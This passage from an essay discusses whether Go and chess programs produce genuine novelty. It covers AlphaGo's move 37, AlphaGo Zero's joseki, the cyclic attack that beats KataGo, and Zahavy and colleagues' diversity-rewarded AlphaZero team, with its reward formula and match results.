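The evidence that people can improve their results against AlphaGo is thin. Hughes and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who measured the quality of professionals' opening moves, not their results against AlphaGo. DeepMind never released the program, so nobody could run that test. AlphaGo's novelty must also end eventually, because Go and the network are both finite. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling some systems open-ended only up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind program that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its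 novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

The definition applies only to a series, so it can't classify a single move such as move 37. AlphaGo Zero's joseki fit better because the program's preferences kept changing during training. It is less clear that they were learnable in the sense the definition requires. Leela Zero adopted and dropped several answers to the 3-3 invasion, and a player who had studied the earlier ones might not have predicted the next.

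Budd and Scarfe use the cyclic attack to object that Go programs may be open-ended to an unaided person, but not to a person helped by an adversarial program, who can learn exactly how the Go programs go wrong. Strictly speaking, the definition is about predicting a program's play, not beating it. Pelrine could foresee that KataGo would neglect its ring, but presumably not most of its other moves. However, Hughes and colleagues defend their classification of AlphaGo by pointing to who wins, and the objection fairly answers that argument.

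The attack also shows that novelty depends heavily on the observer. The rings from the nine rounds of attack and defence would soon have stopped being new to a person, but they stayed new to KataGo's network.

Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo's intelligence narrow and trace both its success and its limits to the fixed rules of Go. The rules make the search manageable. They also help people understand the results, since people invented the game. But self-play within one game can't by itself lead to discoveries that combine ideas from different fields.

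### Whether winning is enough of a goal

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives the best-known argument that a fixed goal is enough to produce novelty. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes an interview in which he describes self-play as a creative process. The program tries something, keeps it if it works, and builds the next small discovery on it, millions of times over. He says it should therefore surprise nobody that some of the results are unknown to people. He told MIT Technology Review that learning entirely from scratch is "almost the essence of creativity".

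Silver's main example is AlphaGo Zero's joseki. He says the program found all the joseki humans played and later discarded some in favour of its own. The published paper documents only five rediscovered joseki, so "all" is an exaggeration, but the paper supports the general pattern he describes. His view of Go is compatible with that of Hughes and colleagues, who accept that self-play produces novelty in the game and doubt only that this extends to science.

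The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, whose work Budd and Scarfe discuss, argues that goals hold back discovery. The steps towards an ambitious goal often look unrelated to it, so a search that rewards only visible progress will miss them. Stanley recommends searching for novelty instead. Self-play reduces this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so even a small improvement wins more games.

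Self-play didn't help find the cyclic attack, because its preparations put a player at a disadvantage and brought no reward in KataGo's own games. The adversary that discovered the attack was also trained to win games of Go, so finding it required a change of opponent rather than of goal.

### A team rewarded for playing differently

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested in chess what a single program misses when it is trained only to win. They trained a team of ten AlphaZero players inside one network, with an extra input to tell the network which player it was. The team played as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero, so each player had only a share of them. One member, player 0, received a reward only for the result. For the others, the reward was

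r = λ × (result) + (1 − λ) × (diversity reward)

where λ sets the balance between winning and being different. To measure difference, the researchers averaged where each player's pieces stood over its games, along with its remaining rights to castle. They then compared each player with its most similar teammate. The diversity reward is

(1 − (D/ℓ)³) × φ · (ψ₁ − ψ₂)

ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the two players' average piece placements, D is the distance between them, ℓ is the desired distance, and φ describes the position just reached. The last part of the formula is large when the position is typical of the player and untypical of its teammate. At half the desired distance, the first factor is 0.875, so the player is rewarded for becoming more distinctive. At the desired distance, the factor is zero and only the result of the game matters. At one and a half times the desired distance, it is about −2.4,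 so the player is rewarded for becoming more like its teammate.

The players developed different styles. They castled at different times and built different pawn structures, and one tended to develop its bishop on the long diagonal. They also chose different moves in eight popular openings, but grandmasters already played all of those moves. The reward made the players differ from each other, but this did not necessarily make their chess new.

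Zahavy and colleagues also tried puzzles that are hard for chess programs. Some were by the physicist Roger Penrose, who designed positions that are easier for people than for computers. In the original Penrose position, White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, and any other move loses. A shorter-trained AlphaZero gave all legal moves about the same prior, and its value network wrongly predicted a win for White. The diverse team solved two of Penrose's positions that the ordinary AlphaZero did not, without having trained on them.

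A team also needs a way to select the right answer from those its members give. When Zahavy and colleagues used the players' search statistics to select an answer, the fully trained team solved about 9 per cent more of a set of 200 hard puzzles than player 0 did alone. On the other four sets, the team gained less than 2 per cent or nothing. It did much better when a puzzle counted as solved if any player had solved it, so the selection method often missed a right answer that one of the players had found.

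In matches against the ordinary AlphaZero, both sides had 400 visits per move. To limit draws, the games started from 74 openings that gave one side a large advantage.

| How the team chose its player | Score against AlphaZero | Elo gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 0 in every game | 54.25% | 30 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50 |
| The best player for each opening, known in advance | 58.6% | 60 |

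Zahavy and colleagues got the gain of 50 points by choosing each player based on its results in hundreds of other games from the same opening against the same opponent. A team facing an unfamiliar opponent would have no such record. Player 0's gain of 30 points needs no selection, and it is more surprising because player 0 was rewarded only for the result. It probably improved because it shared a network with players that had seen other kinds of positions, and because it played against them.

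Part of the benefit may come simply from having several players, since three ordinary AlphaZeros, trained separately, together solved more puzzles than one did. But three diverse teams gained considerably more, and training a diverse team takes about as much compute as training one AlphaZero.

People wrote the diversity reward, so the players did not choose what to pursue. People decided that piece placement should vary, how much it should differ between players, and how to weigh that difference against winning. The result does not show that programs need goals beyond winning, or goals of their own.

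Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the ordinary program was limited more by its lack of experience than by its goal. Zahavy and colleagues let a shorter-trained AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions. They didn't show it the solutions, and its reward was still the result of the game. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 12 to 76 per cent on one set and from 4 to 96 per cent on the set with Penrose's positions. With more varied starting positions and more exploration, it solved all but one.

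AlphaZero's training did not carry over very far to other positions. After training on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88 per cent of the rest, but the figure was only 12 per cent when it trained on one of Penrose's own positions and was tested on another. KataGo had similar trouble with rings of unfamiliar shapes. A single player that maximises wins encounters too narrow a range of positions, and rewarding variety is one way to widen it. The experiment can't test Hughes and colleagues' claim about fixed rules, because every player in it played chess.

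### The three discoveries compared

Most of these accounts focus on how new an idea is, with less on which opponents it works against and who can explain it. The three discoveries differ most in the last two respects.

| | New to whom | Useful against whom | Explicable by whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move 37 | Professionals, who knew the shoulder hit but avoided it on the fifth line | Any opponent, though other moves were about as good | Professionals, in general terms and after seeing it; its exact value depends on judgement that is hard to put into words |
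| AlphaGo Zero's new joseki | Professionals; at least one sequence has no known precedent | Strong opponents in general, as far as programs can judge, but the gain is too small to decide most games between people | Professionals for the main idea, such as leaving out the last moves of the 3-3 invasion; small preferences between variations remain unexplained |
| The cyclic attack | Go programs and the people who relied on them; capturing a ring is an ordinary tactic | Programs that misjudge rings; the adversary that found it loses to human beginners | Any strong player, who can teach a novice the danger in minutes; researchers only partly understand why the networks miss it |
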